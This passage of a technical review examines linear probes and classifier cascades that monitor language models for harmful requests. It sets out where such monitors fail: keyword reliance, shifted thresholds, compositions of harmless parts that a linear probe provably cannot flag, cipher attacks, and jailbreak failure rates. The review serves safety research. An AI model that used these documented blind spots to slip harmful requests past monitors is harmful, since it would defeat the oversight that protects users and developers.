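*Pair ranking* is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one on the same subject. It was between 0.83 and 0.93, and higher than AUROC for every model. AUROC compares each harmful request with all the harmless ones, including those on other subjects.

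An invented example with two pairs shows how pair ranking and AUROC can differ. The harmful and harmless requests about malware score 5 and 4, and those about picking locks score 2 and 1. Both pairs are in the right order, so pair ranking is 1. But the harmful request about locks scores below the harmless one about malware, so AUROC is 0.75, and every threshold misclassifies at least one of the four requests. The subject adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, which cancels when we compare the two but not when we apply one threshold to all four requests.

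The study tested for this effect by pairing each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same broad category. Pair ranking fell from 0.83 to 0.71 for the Llama probe. It also fell for the other four probes, although the drop from 0.93 to 0.88 for Qwen 2.5 32B could be chance. The subject within a category therefore seems to shift the scores of both requests in a pair, at least for four of the models.

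### How much a new threshold helps

The harmless matched requests scored well above the harmless XSTest prompts, so the probes' original thresholds were too low for them. The balanced error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged. Guessing gives a balanced error of 50 per cent, and the five probes had errors of between 37 and 50 per cent at their original thresholds.

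When the study chose a new threshold using some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest, the balanced error fell to between 23 and 33 per cent. The displaced threshold therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the error. The remaining error comes from how the probe ranks the requests, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

Logistic regression, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, had the opposite problem. Its AUROC on the matched pairs was somewhat better, at 0.799 to 0.893. At its transferred threshold, it flagged only 1 to 7 per cent of the harmless requests, but it caught only 43 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones. Whether a transferred threshold is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the probe's training method.

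### What training on matched pairs recovers

The activations contain the information needed to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones in matched pairs. In three of the models, classifiers trained on such pairs had an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. On two of the other sets, with 120 and 217 pairs, their AUROC was between 0.930 and 0.982.

However, this recovery doesn't show that the classifiers detect the requested action. The study also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either words and word pairs or short character sequences.

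| Training data | Words, matched pairs | Characters, matched pairs | Activations, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535 | 0.567 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Matched pairs | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.980–0.995 |

The first row shows that broad training also failed for the text classifiers. Their AUROCs on the broad test were 0.976 and 0.987, so that test can't distinguish a good probe from a word counter. The activation probes kept more of their ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones than the text classifiers did, so they probably use information beyond the words.

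The second row gives less reason to think that training on matched pairs makes a probe detect intent. A classifier that uses only the words of the requests nearly solves the task once it has been trained on similar pairs. The harmless requests may, for example, contain words such as "review" or "authorised" more often. An AUROC of 0.99 on matched pairs should therefore be judged against this text baseline, which logistic regression on the activations beats by 0.03 to 0.04.

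### How far the matched-pair result extends

With only seventy pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the Llama probe's AUROC runs from 0.648 to 0.761, but the fall from 0.998 is far larger than this uncertainty. Probe performance also fell in every model on the other three sets, where the probes flagged 47 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests.

Other developers had modified two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to stop them refusing requests. These changes are unlikely to have caused the result, because the three unmodified models showed the same pattern.

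The quality of the pairs is a more serious concern. A language model used as a second judge agreed with the manual label for 94 per cent of the requests, and excluding the disputed pairs changed AUROC by at most 0.023. But the model rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72 per cent of pairs. Some pairs therefore differ in more than the requested action, which may have made them easier for the text classifiers.

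Pooling could explain part of the failure. The main probes took the largest value of each activation entry over the first 64 tokens of the request. If "malware" raises an entry, a later word such as "authorised" can't lower that maximum.

The study also tested probes that averaged over tokens, used each model's chat format and were trained on 3,008 requests in 43 categories, with no matched pairs. With whitening, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class, these probes ranked the harmful request above the harmless one in all 70 pairs, with an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.974. With thresholds set on their own reference data, they flagged 94 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests and 16 to 26 per cent of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they flagged 81 to 91 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 to 14 per cent of the harmless ones.

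This is arguably the most useful result in the paper, because it suggests that the worst failures come from one way of building a probe. The researcher changed the pooling, chat format, training data and method together, so we can't tell which of them helped. He also chose these probes for the threshold test after seeing how well they ranked the matched pairs, which may make them look a little better than they are. Even taken at face value, a false-positive rate of 16 per cent would be far too high for most products.

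One test suggests that a better readout could improve accuracy. On 151 pairs, Qwen 2.5 32B picked the more harmful request 98 per cent of the time when shown both requests, while its difference-of-means probe ranked 87 per cent of the pairs correctly. The model saw the two requests side by side, so the gap may overstate how much a probe on single requests could improve.

### Training on the difficult prompts

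AdvBench and Alpaca may be too easy to tell apart, so one alternative is to train probes on XSTest itself. Tsatsos (2026) did this for four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He grouped each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, and tested the probes only on groups left out of training.

The probes had an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier given only the text. Comparing requests on the same subject is a much fairer test than comparing AdvBench with Alpaca, and these results are good evidence that the probes use more than individual words.

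The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, which contains prompts that its moderation process labeled toxic and prompts that sound harmful but were labeled safe. AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes and was 0.640 for the text classifier. The gap was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| OR-Bench and Alpaca prompts | Share flagged by the four probes |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59–81% |
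| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The probes clearly respond to whether a prompt looks harmful, although some of the apparent false alarms could be labelling errors in OR-Bench. Their scores also shifted between datasets, so a threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after developers turn its base model into a new model. One kind of new model was a distilled model, which developers make by training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 30 to 35 degrees during distillation, but the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

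If the activations in each class varied equally in every direction, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would still keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is 82 per cent at 35 degrees. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that didn't affect their scores. AUROC was again nearly unchanged, but the share of harmless prompts that sounded harmful and were flagged at the threshold rose to between 38 and 68 per cent.

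### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes on several language models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The paper concludes that the probes rely heavily on surface cues and calls them "sophisticated keyword counters".

A probe that has lost its cues should fall to an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe still separates the two classes well but in the wrong order. Either the remaining text contains cues that point the wrong way, or the removal changed the two classes differently. For example, cutting many words from the harmful requests and few from the harmless ones could reverse the order if the probe gives shorter texts lower scores. The result shows that removing words can greatly change a probe's output, but it is much weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about harm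 apart from keywords.

### Evidence that harm is linearly readable

Llorente-Saguer (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about probes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. He tested 12 small models from four families, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models with refusal removed. For each model, he fitted one direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, then tested it on further requests from these datasets and on HarmBench, JailbreakBench (another set of harmful requests) and the safe part of XSTest.

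The probes had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7 per cent of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Punctuation was first removed from the ends of the requests, because AdvBench requests end in a full stop and Alpaca requests usually don't. Otherwise, a classifier could have separated the two datasets almost perfectly using the full stop alone.

These results seem to contradict the collapse that Wang and colleagues found on new datasets. The difference in training data probably explains this. Llorente-Saguer trained on harmful instructions and tested largely on other harmful instructions, so the format didn't change from questions to instructions between training and testing.

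The finding that harmfulness is linearly decodable across model families is compatible with *The Entanglement Wall*, which adapted its main probe from Llorente-Saguer's work. A probe can generalise well from one collection of plainly harmful requests to another and still fail when the harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. The finding across model families concerns an easier contrast than this one.

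His geometric results also give reason not to speak of a single harm direction, because the direction a probe finds depends partly on how the researcher pools the activations. In the same layer, taking the maximum over tokens gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one found by reading only the last token, even though both distinguished harmful from harmless requests well.

Some evidence suggests that probes respond to more than the literal text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) applied probes to models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers that disguise individual characters. Probes trained on the original models reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on attacks written in these ciphers. The probes can't have relied on the ordinary spelling of alarming words. However, a model that has learned the cipher may represent the same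 words internally, so the probes could still be detecting vocabulary.

### Contrastive pairs and hard negatives

The most direct fix is to train on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. A difference-of-means probe then doesn't pick up the subject through correlation, although the subject can still affect the score if its direction overlaps with the probe's. The wording of each pair also has to match as closely as possible. Otherwise, the probe can learn new verbal cues, as the text classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall* evidently did.

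*The Illusion of Intent* proposes *contrastive intent probing*, which trains probes on pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent. It reports a substantial improvement on such pairs in a pilot study. *The Entanglement Wall* supports the general idea, since its classifiers trained on 70 matched pairs worked on hundreds of new ones. But one person selected all those pairs under similar rules, so it is unclear how well such training would work on requests from real users.

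Developers can also train on hard negatives, which are harmless texts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a cybersecurity monitor's harmless examples need to include ordinary security work so that the monitor doesn't flag text for its subject alone. Hard negatives are easier to collect than matched pairs because they don't have to be paired with harmful texts. Kramár and colleagues used hard negatives for Google DeepMind's production probes.

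Hard negatives don't always prevent false alarms. XSTest's safe prompts are hard negatives by design, and Tsatsos's probes still flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos and colleagues report that false alarms also persisted in Constitutional Classifiers++, a monitoring system that applies probes to whole exchanges, although its training data included plenty of harmless text from the relevant fields. They argue that these false alarms are partly caused by the way a probe combines its scores over a long text.

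### Requiring more than one suspicious word

A monitor for long exchanges usually scores every token and then combines the scores. The rule for combining them matters because researchers often label whole exchanges rather than individual tokens. One Google DeepMind design, as described by He and colleagues, averages scores within short windows and takes the highest average. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows. Under either rule, one passage full of alarming terms can make a harmless biology discussion look dangerous.

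He and colleagues changed the training objective in two ways. Their probe first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at each position t:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The score for the whole exchange is the average of the K highest window scores, with K = 8 in the main experiments. Training pushes this average up for harmful exchanges and down for harmless ones. Using an average is meant to ensure that a verdict of "harmful" has support from several windows.

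The rule doesn't require eight separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap. A single token with a score of 64 among tokens that score 0 gives 16 consecutive windows a score of 4. The eight highest windows then all contain that token, and their average is 4, the same as the maximum. The rule does reduce the influence of a peak that spans fewer than eight windows.

The second change is a penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to harmless training exchanges. It computes the variance of the window scores, giving more weight to windows that look more suspicious:

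penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and μ is the average score weighted by pₜ. With the study's settings, four windows with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 get a penalty of about 3.7, while four windows that each score 1 get none. Both sets have an unweighted average of 1, so the penalty specifically discourages isolated peaks.

He and colleagues did not apply the penalty to harmful exchanges because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as an initial request and a later follow-up. Detection got worse when they applied it to harmful exchanges too.

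### What segment coherence gains

He and colleagues tested the method on conversations about biological and chemical weapons, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared it with several existing probes, including the one from Constitutional Classifiers++. Their main result is a 35.55 per cent gain in the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The abstract does not make clear whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. If the earlier probe caught half of the harmful exchanges, the new one would catch 68 per cent in the first case and 86 per cent in the second.

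In the same comparison, AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982. AUROC can change little while detection at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent changes a lot, because AUROC averages over all false-positive rates and a deployed monitor can use only the lowest ones. Llorente-Saguer found the same pattern. His optimised directions had an average AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.975 for his difference-of-means directions, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent they caught 79.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 70.6 per cent.

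The improvement was smaller outside biology. He and colleagues measured it with a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false-positive rates. On chemical weapons, the new method scored between 1.6 and 7.9 points higher than the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe, depending on the model. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain was at most 1.1 points, and the new method trailed the best existing probe by up to 1.4 points. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data, so there was less text to accumulate evidence from.

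These tests only partly compare harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. One of the two main biology tests took its 11,000 harmless examples from ordinary user conversations, most of which were presumably unrelated to biology. The other used biological conversations for both classes, and the chemistry test included legitimate scientific questions among its harmless examples, but neither of these two tests used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

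As *The Entanglement Wall* points out, He and colleagues also measured the 1 per cent false-positive rate on each test set's harmless examples. The gain therefore shows that the method ranks exchanges better when few false positives are allowed. A developer would have to fix the threshold before seeing users' conversations, and the matched-pair results show how much the false-positive rate can then change.

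## Harmful requests made of harmless parts

The matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall* differ in the action requested, so the harmful request in each pair contains something that points to the harm. In some requests, no single part points to the harm because each part is harmless and only the combination is dangerous, such as a dinner with peanut sauce for a guest who has a peanut allergy.

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), a study of video moderation, defines the case as one where every component is harmless when judged alone but some combination of at least two is harmful. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses almost the same definition, requiring the user's instruction and every screen to be harmless individually but harmful together. Each of its tasks needs a fact about a person, a fact about an object and a link between them, and no page contains more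 than one of the three.

Whether a request fits the definition depends on how we divide it. If the parts are single words, nearly every harmful request qualifies, because its words are harmless on their own. The interesting cases have parts large enough for a person to judge separately, such as a picture, a paragraph or one step in a task.

### A probe can detect one combination

Suppose a request is harmful only when it contains all of k components, whose concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A probe that gives each direction a weight of 1 counts the components. A request with all of them scores k and a request with one missing scores k − 1, so a threshold of k − ½ separates them.

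The margin, meaning the distance from the threshold to the nearest score, shrinks as k grows. To compare it with the noise we have to scale the weights to a total length of 1, which makes each weight 1/√k. The two scores are then k/√k and (k − 1)/√k. They are 1/√k apart, so the margin is

1 / (2√k)

No other weights give a larger margin. The average of the k activations that each lack one component has 1 − 1/k in every entry, so its distance from the activation with all the components is 1/√k. A straight boundary with all the incomplete requests on one side also has their average on that side, so it can't be more than half this distance from both the average and the complete request.

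The table gives the error rates on the hardest texts, which contain either all the components or all but one, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Components k | Margin | Errors on the hardest texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 27% |

These figures assume that the threshold is correctly placed, which depends on the training texts. If the harmless training texts contain none of the components, the difference of means still points in the right direction, but the midpoint threshold is k/2, so a probe for four components flags texts that contain any three. The training set therefore needs harmless texts with all but one of the components.

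### Two combinations can be impossible

A linear probe can fail completely when it matters which components go together. Consider four components of a dinner:

- a: a guest with a peanut allergy
- b: a peanut sauce
- c: a cheese sauce
- d: a guest with a milk allergy

The dinners a + b and c + d are dangerous, while a + c and b + d are safe. Let s_a be the amount that component a adds to the probe's score, and likewise for the others, and let t be the threshold. To flag both dangerous dinners, the probe needs

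s_a + s_b > t and s_c + s_d > t

which means that the four amounts add up to more than 2t. To pass both safe dinners, it needs

s_a + s_c ≤ t and s_b + s_d ≤ t

which means that the same four amounts add up to at most 2t. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights and threshold classifies all four dinners correctly.

The proof holds for concept directions of any length and at any angle to each other, and more training data can't help. The best possible probe gets three of the four dinners right. If the four dinners are equally common, AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. The two dangerous scores add up to the same total as the two safe ones, so one pair always lies inside the other. For example, if the dangerous dinners score 3 and 1 and the safe ones 2.5 and 1.5, the first dangerous dinner outranks both safe ones and the second outranks neither. A linear probe fails on XOR for much the same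 reason.

The problem disappears if every sauce in one group is dangerous to every guest in another. A probe can then detect a single conjunction of two components, "nut sauce" and "nut allergy".

It also disappears if the language model has already computed that the guest can't eat the sauce. Suppose the model then marks those dinners by adding a separate direction e to the activation with strength r. The additive model no longer holds, and a probe that reads only e separates the dangerous dinners from the safe ones with a margin of r/2. So the probe can succeed if the language model has computed the combination and stored the result at the layer the probe reads.

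Before the first attention block, each token's activation depends only on that token and possibly its position. An average of these activations is a sum of separate contributions from each token, so the impossibility proof applies almost exactly. Later layers can combine the parts but are not guaranteed to. Lu and colleagues found that language models make more mistakes on combinations of concepts whose directions overlap.

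### Hateful memes

Researchers studied harmful combinations of harmless parts before they studied probes for harmful requests. Facebook AI released a dataset of more than 10,000 memes in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) to test whether a classifier could use an image and its caption together. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of a compliment on how someone smells, which becomes an insult beside a picture of a skunk.

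The dataset's main innovation was the *benign confounder*. For a hateful meme, the team looked for the smallest replacement of either the image or the text that would make it harmless. This also tested whether one part was hateful by itself, because if no replacement text could make a meme harmless, the harm was in its image. When only one part was hateful, it was almost always the text.

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) gives the make-up of the evaluation data:

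| Type of meme | Share |
|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% |
| Hateful in one part alone | 10% |
| Harmless, same image as a hateful meme but new text | 20% |
| Harmless, same text as a hateful meme but new image | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | 10% |

A text-only classifier gives the same answer to two memes with the same text. If each harmless meme in the fourth row has its own hateful partner, the classifier gets at least one of each pair wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80 per cent. Actual accuracy was much lower, even for systems that used both text and image. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the competition's third-placed entry, reports an accuracy of 64.73 per cent for earlier state-of-the-art methods, well below human accuracy.

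However, the design doesn't force a classifier to compute how the image and text interact. A hateful meme and its two confounders cover three of the four possible combinations (both original parts, the original image with different text, and the original text with a different image), and only the first is hateful. A system could in principle score the image and text separately, add the scores and apply a threshold, as a linear probe does with a single conjunction.

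The style of the replacement texts may also reveal the label. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most hateful memes were made harmless by replacing their text with a description of the image. A classifier could therefore learn that caption-like text is usually harmless.

### Four cells for an image and a request

The most relevant measurements of activations come from Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, who studied models that take an image and a text prompt. They started from 167 items in SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the prompt are each harmless but become harmful together. For each item they built four cells:

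| | Original prompt | Harmless substitute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | Harmful, 1 example | Harmless, 2 examples |
| **Harmless substitute image** | Harmless, 2 examples | Harmless, 1 example |

That makes six examples per item and 1,002 in total. Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over the text tokens after the image and tested layers 14 to 27. They fitted directions on half of the items and tested them on the other half, keeping all six examples of an item in the same half. The table gives the AUROC for separating the harmful cell from the other three at the best layer.

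| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.899 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Difference of means, whitened | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Difference of means | 0.829 | 0.845 |
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 0.669 |

A linear probe can clearly pick out the harmful cell in these models. The random directions score above 0.5 partly because the test fits a small classifier to four of them and reports the best layer, so 0.829 is less impressive than it looks. Choosing the best layer would also slightly inflate the other methods' scores.

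Contrastive activation addition, one of the other methods, averages the difference between each item's harmful example and its harmless ones. With the same six examples per item, this should equal the difference of means, and Lee and colleagues say that the two coincide. The two methods match on Qwen, but on LLaVA their AUROCs are 0.915 and 0.845, so the LLaVA figures need some caution.

#### What the direction contains

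Lee and colleagues explain why separating the cells doesn't isolate the combination. Let τ be the change that the original image makes to the activation, ρ the change that the original prompt makes, and ξ any further change that occurs only when both are present. Writing h₀ for the activation with neither, the average activations are:

| Cell | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither original part | h₀ |
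| Original image only | h₀ + τ |
| Original prompt only | h₀ + ρ |
| Both | h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ |

Of the five harmless examples per item, two contain τ and two contain ρ, so their average is h₀ + ⅖τ + ⅖ρ. Subtracting this from the harmful cell gives

ξ + ⅗(τ + ρ)

The difference-of-means direction therefore includes the combination along with three-fifths of each separate effect. In their words, it is "not one that isolates it".

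A probe could separate the cells even if ξ were 0. If τ and ρ are orthogonal unit vectors, a probe along τ + ρ scores 2 for the harmful cell, 1 for cells with one original part and 0 for the remaining cell. Without noise, the AUROC is 1. We would therefore expect perfect separation for a single conjunction whether or not the model represents the danger.

For the additive explanation to work on new items too, the original images must share some feature that the substitute images lack, and so must the original prompts relative to their substitutes. This is quite plausible. The original prompts describe particular situations, while each substitute is a generic harmless question, so a probe could learn to recognise the benchmark's style of prompt.

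Subtracting both single-part cells from the harmful one and then adding the fourth cancels τ and ρ, leaving only ξ. Lee and colleagues also calculated this direction but give no AUROC for it. A simpler test would pair the image from one item with the prompt from another. These pairs would usually be harmless, so each part would appear in both harmful and harmless examples. No additive probe could solve that test, by the same argument as for the two allergies.

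#### Models trained on the combination

Both models in the table had also been trained to refuse such combinations. After this training, the share of benchmark items answered safely rose from 26.3 to 69.5 per cent for Qwen and from 13.2 to 73.7 per cent for LLaVA. The AUROCs may therefore reflect what the training added, and they don't show that a model without this training stores the combination.

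It is hard to keep harm out of the parts when writing training examples. Lee and colleagues asked a large model to write prompts that were innocent alone but harmful with a given photograph. It declined for 93 per cent of 122,218 photographs and wrote 8,211 examples. Three automatic checks then rejected 3,244 because the prompt didn't look harmless alone, 908 because the model had misread the photograph, and 3,349 because the combination wasn't harmful, which left 710. Without such checks, most examples in a dataset would probably fail to combine harmless parts into a harmful whole.

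Each surviving image appeared in training with one prompt the model should refuse and one it should answer, but no such prompt appeared with a harmless image. A model could have learned much of the task from the prompts alone.

### Risk spread over a series of actions

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary. A *trajectory* is the complete record of a series of actions, including the instructions, tool calls and results. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained linear probes to classify whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. They compared the probes with guard models, which are separate language models that read a text and output a safety label.

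The data came from six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. The probe read one layer of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model that was given no further training, as it processed each trajectory. The table gives the probe's macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes. AgentDoG-4B was the strongest guard model overall.

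| Benchmark | AgentDoG-4B | Probe trained on all six | Probe trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 77.5 | 41.7 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 93.5 | 59.8 |
| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 85.2 | 73.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 67.9 | 56.2 |
| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 65.1 | 58.8 |
| Average | 62.3 | 80.7 | 62.6 |

The probe's 18-point lead almost disappears on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. (The last column uses all the trajectories in each benchmark, on which AgentDoG averages 61.1.) Much of the lead therefore seems to come from learning what each benchmark's trajectories look like and what counts as unsafe in that benchmark. Choosing a new threshold for AgentDoG on each benchmark's training data raised its average to only 65.5, so the guard's threshold explains only a small part of the gap.

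More elaborate readouts, which combine several probes or layers, reached 86.2 on familiar benchmarks and 65.7 on new ones. The simple probe has 5,121 trainable parameters and took 0.36 hours to train. Retraining the whole model took 2.11 hours and scored 3.5 points higher than the probe. A readout took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, while the guard models that generate a label took 53 (AgentDoG) and 215 (Qwen3Guard-4B).

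#### Were the single steps harmless?

These scores don't show that a probe can detect harm spread across individually harmless steps. Jiao and Anderson label a trajectory unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe, so one plainly harmful message is enough for that label. Some benchmarks include harmful requests and output, and the scores don't separate these from cases where each step looks harmless.

A smaller experiment comes much closer. It used 180 pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The messages and final action were the same in both versions, so they can't show which one is unsafe. In the unsafe version, the description no longer explained the tool's inputs clearly, so the agent might put sensitive information in the wrong place.

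Three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance. On held-out pairs, a difference-of-means direction ranked up to 94 per cent correctly using the guards' activations and 98 per cent using those of general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

Jiao and Anderson then made the same change to a tool that the agent never called. The probe ranked this control above the original only 54 per cent of the time, and ranked the unsafe version above the control 96 per cent of the time. If the probe only detected a poor description somewhere in the trajectory, it should have reacted to the control as strongly as to the unsafe version. These results are good evidence that the model connects an action with the description of the tool it uses, and stores something about that connection where a linear probe can read it.

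The experiment is weaker evidence about harm, because the model may only have represented that the chosen tool is badly documented, and nobody reran the trajectories to see whether the change caused a problem. The experiment also compares scores within pairs, so it doesn't show that one threshold would work for all pairs.

#### Harmful messages and unsafe actions

Jiao and Anderson also estimated a direction for openly harmful content, from 258 pairs in which the agent declined or went along with a request. Its cosine with the direction for unsafe tool use was close to 0 in most layers. When they estimated each direction twice from separate halves of the data, the two estimates agreed well (up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama), so noise alone doesn't explain the low cosine. A probe trained only on harmful messages may therefore miss actions that are unsafe because of their context.

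The two directions came from different datasets, which could explain part of the difference. As a control, Jiao and Anderson repeated the comparison within ATBench after removing the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from safe ones. Probes for each kind of risk then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

This control is weaker evidence than it seems. If all the directions are differences of means, removing the shared one makes the remaining two point in exactly opposite directions. For example, suppose the two groups are equally large and their average activations differ from the safe average by (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing the component along their sum leaves (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3). Each remaining direction would then have an AUROC below 0.5 on the other kind of risk, even though the original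 directions were similar.

### Probes that multiply

If the model hasn't computed the combination, a probe can try to compute it. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a polynomial probe, which adds products of the activation's entries to the usual weighted sum. Its score up to the second degree is

s = b + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)²

Each uᵣ is a learned direction and each λᵣ a learned weight. Squaring uᵣ·h produces products of pairs of entries of h, and higher degrees add products of three or more.

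One squared term is enough to separate the safe dinners from the unsafe ones. Assume the directions are at right angles and have length 1, and let u = d_a + d_b − d_c − d_d. Then u·h is 2 for a + b, −2 for c + d, and 0 for both safe dinners. Squaring gives 4, 4, 0 and 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

The squared terms also keep the probe small. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, giving every product of two entries its own weight would require over eight million weights, and products of three would require billions. Oldfield and colleagues used 64 directions for each degree up to the fifth, which needs about 262,000 weights per degree. The whole probe was about 0.005 per cent of the size of Gemma 3 27B.

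They train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add one degree at a time. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and calculate the higher terms only for doubtful cases. In their tests, this approach often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

Accuracy improved slightly. The table gives F1 scores on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial.

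| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial, fifth degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. Both probes scored roughly 10 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out training data, so the change of data affected scores far more than the shape of the boundary did. The polynomial probe's gains were larger for some models and categories of harm, where it raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent.

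These results are weak evidence about harmful requests made of harmless parts, because WildGuardMix wasn't designed to test them. Few of its prompts may depend on a combination of parts, or the models may have already computed the combinations that matter, so a linear probe could detect them too.

A polynomial probe also has to learn from labelled examples which parts are dangerous together. Training it on peanut and milk allergies doesn't teach it about shellfish, unless the language model represents allergies and ingredients in a way that lets the same products of activations detect every dangerous pair. The language model has probably already learned about shellfish allergies, which is a reason to prefer activations from a point where it has used that information. Oldfield and colleagues expect polynomial probes to need stronger protection against overfitting when there is little training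 data. Carefully checked examples of harmful requests made of harmless parts are scarce.

### Reading the answer as well

A model has to combine the parts of a request to answer it, so the combination may be easier to detect in the answer than in the request. This is one motivation for the Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The new one uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it.

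Cunningham and colleagues also trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4's activations during the exchange. Each label applies to a whole exchange, which creates a problem if a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin identically. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team therefore gave most of the training weight to the positions with the highest scores, so that the probe can score the beginning as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appears.

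The best probe read all the model's layers at once, and probes on fewer layers did worse. This could be because the model computes different combinations at different depths, or just because more layers provide more information.

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. It then averages the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a failure means that a single method worked on more than five of the eight questions.

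| System | Relative computing cost | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

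The improvement in robustness is less certain because failures were rare. The oldest system had 13 failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect about 4 failures in 226,000 attempts, and 2 or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The final system had 1 failure in 198,000 attempts, where we would expect 3.7 at the oldest system's rate. The first two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

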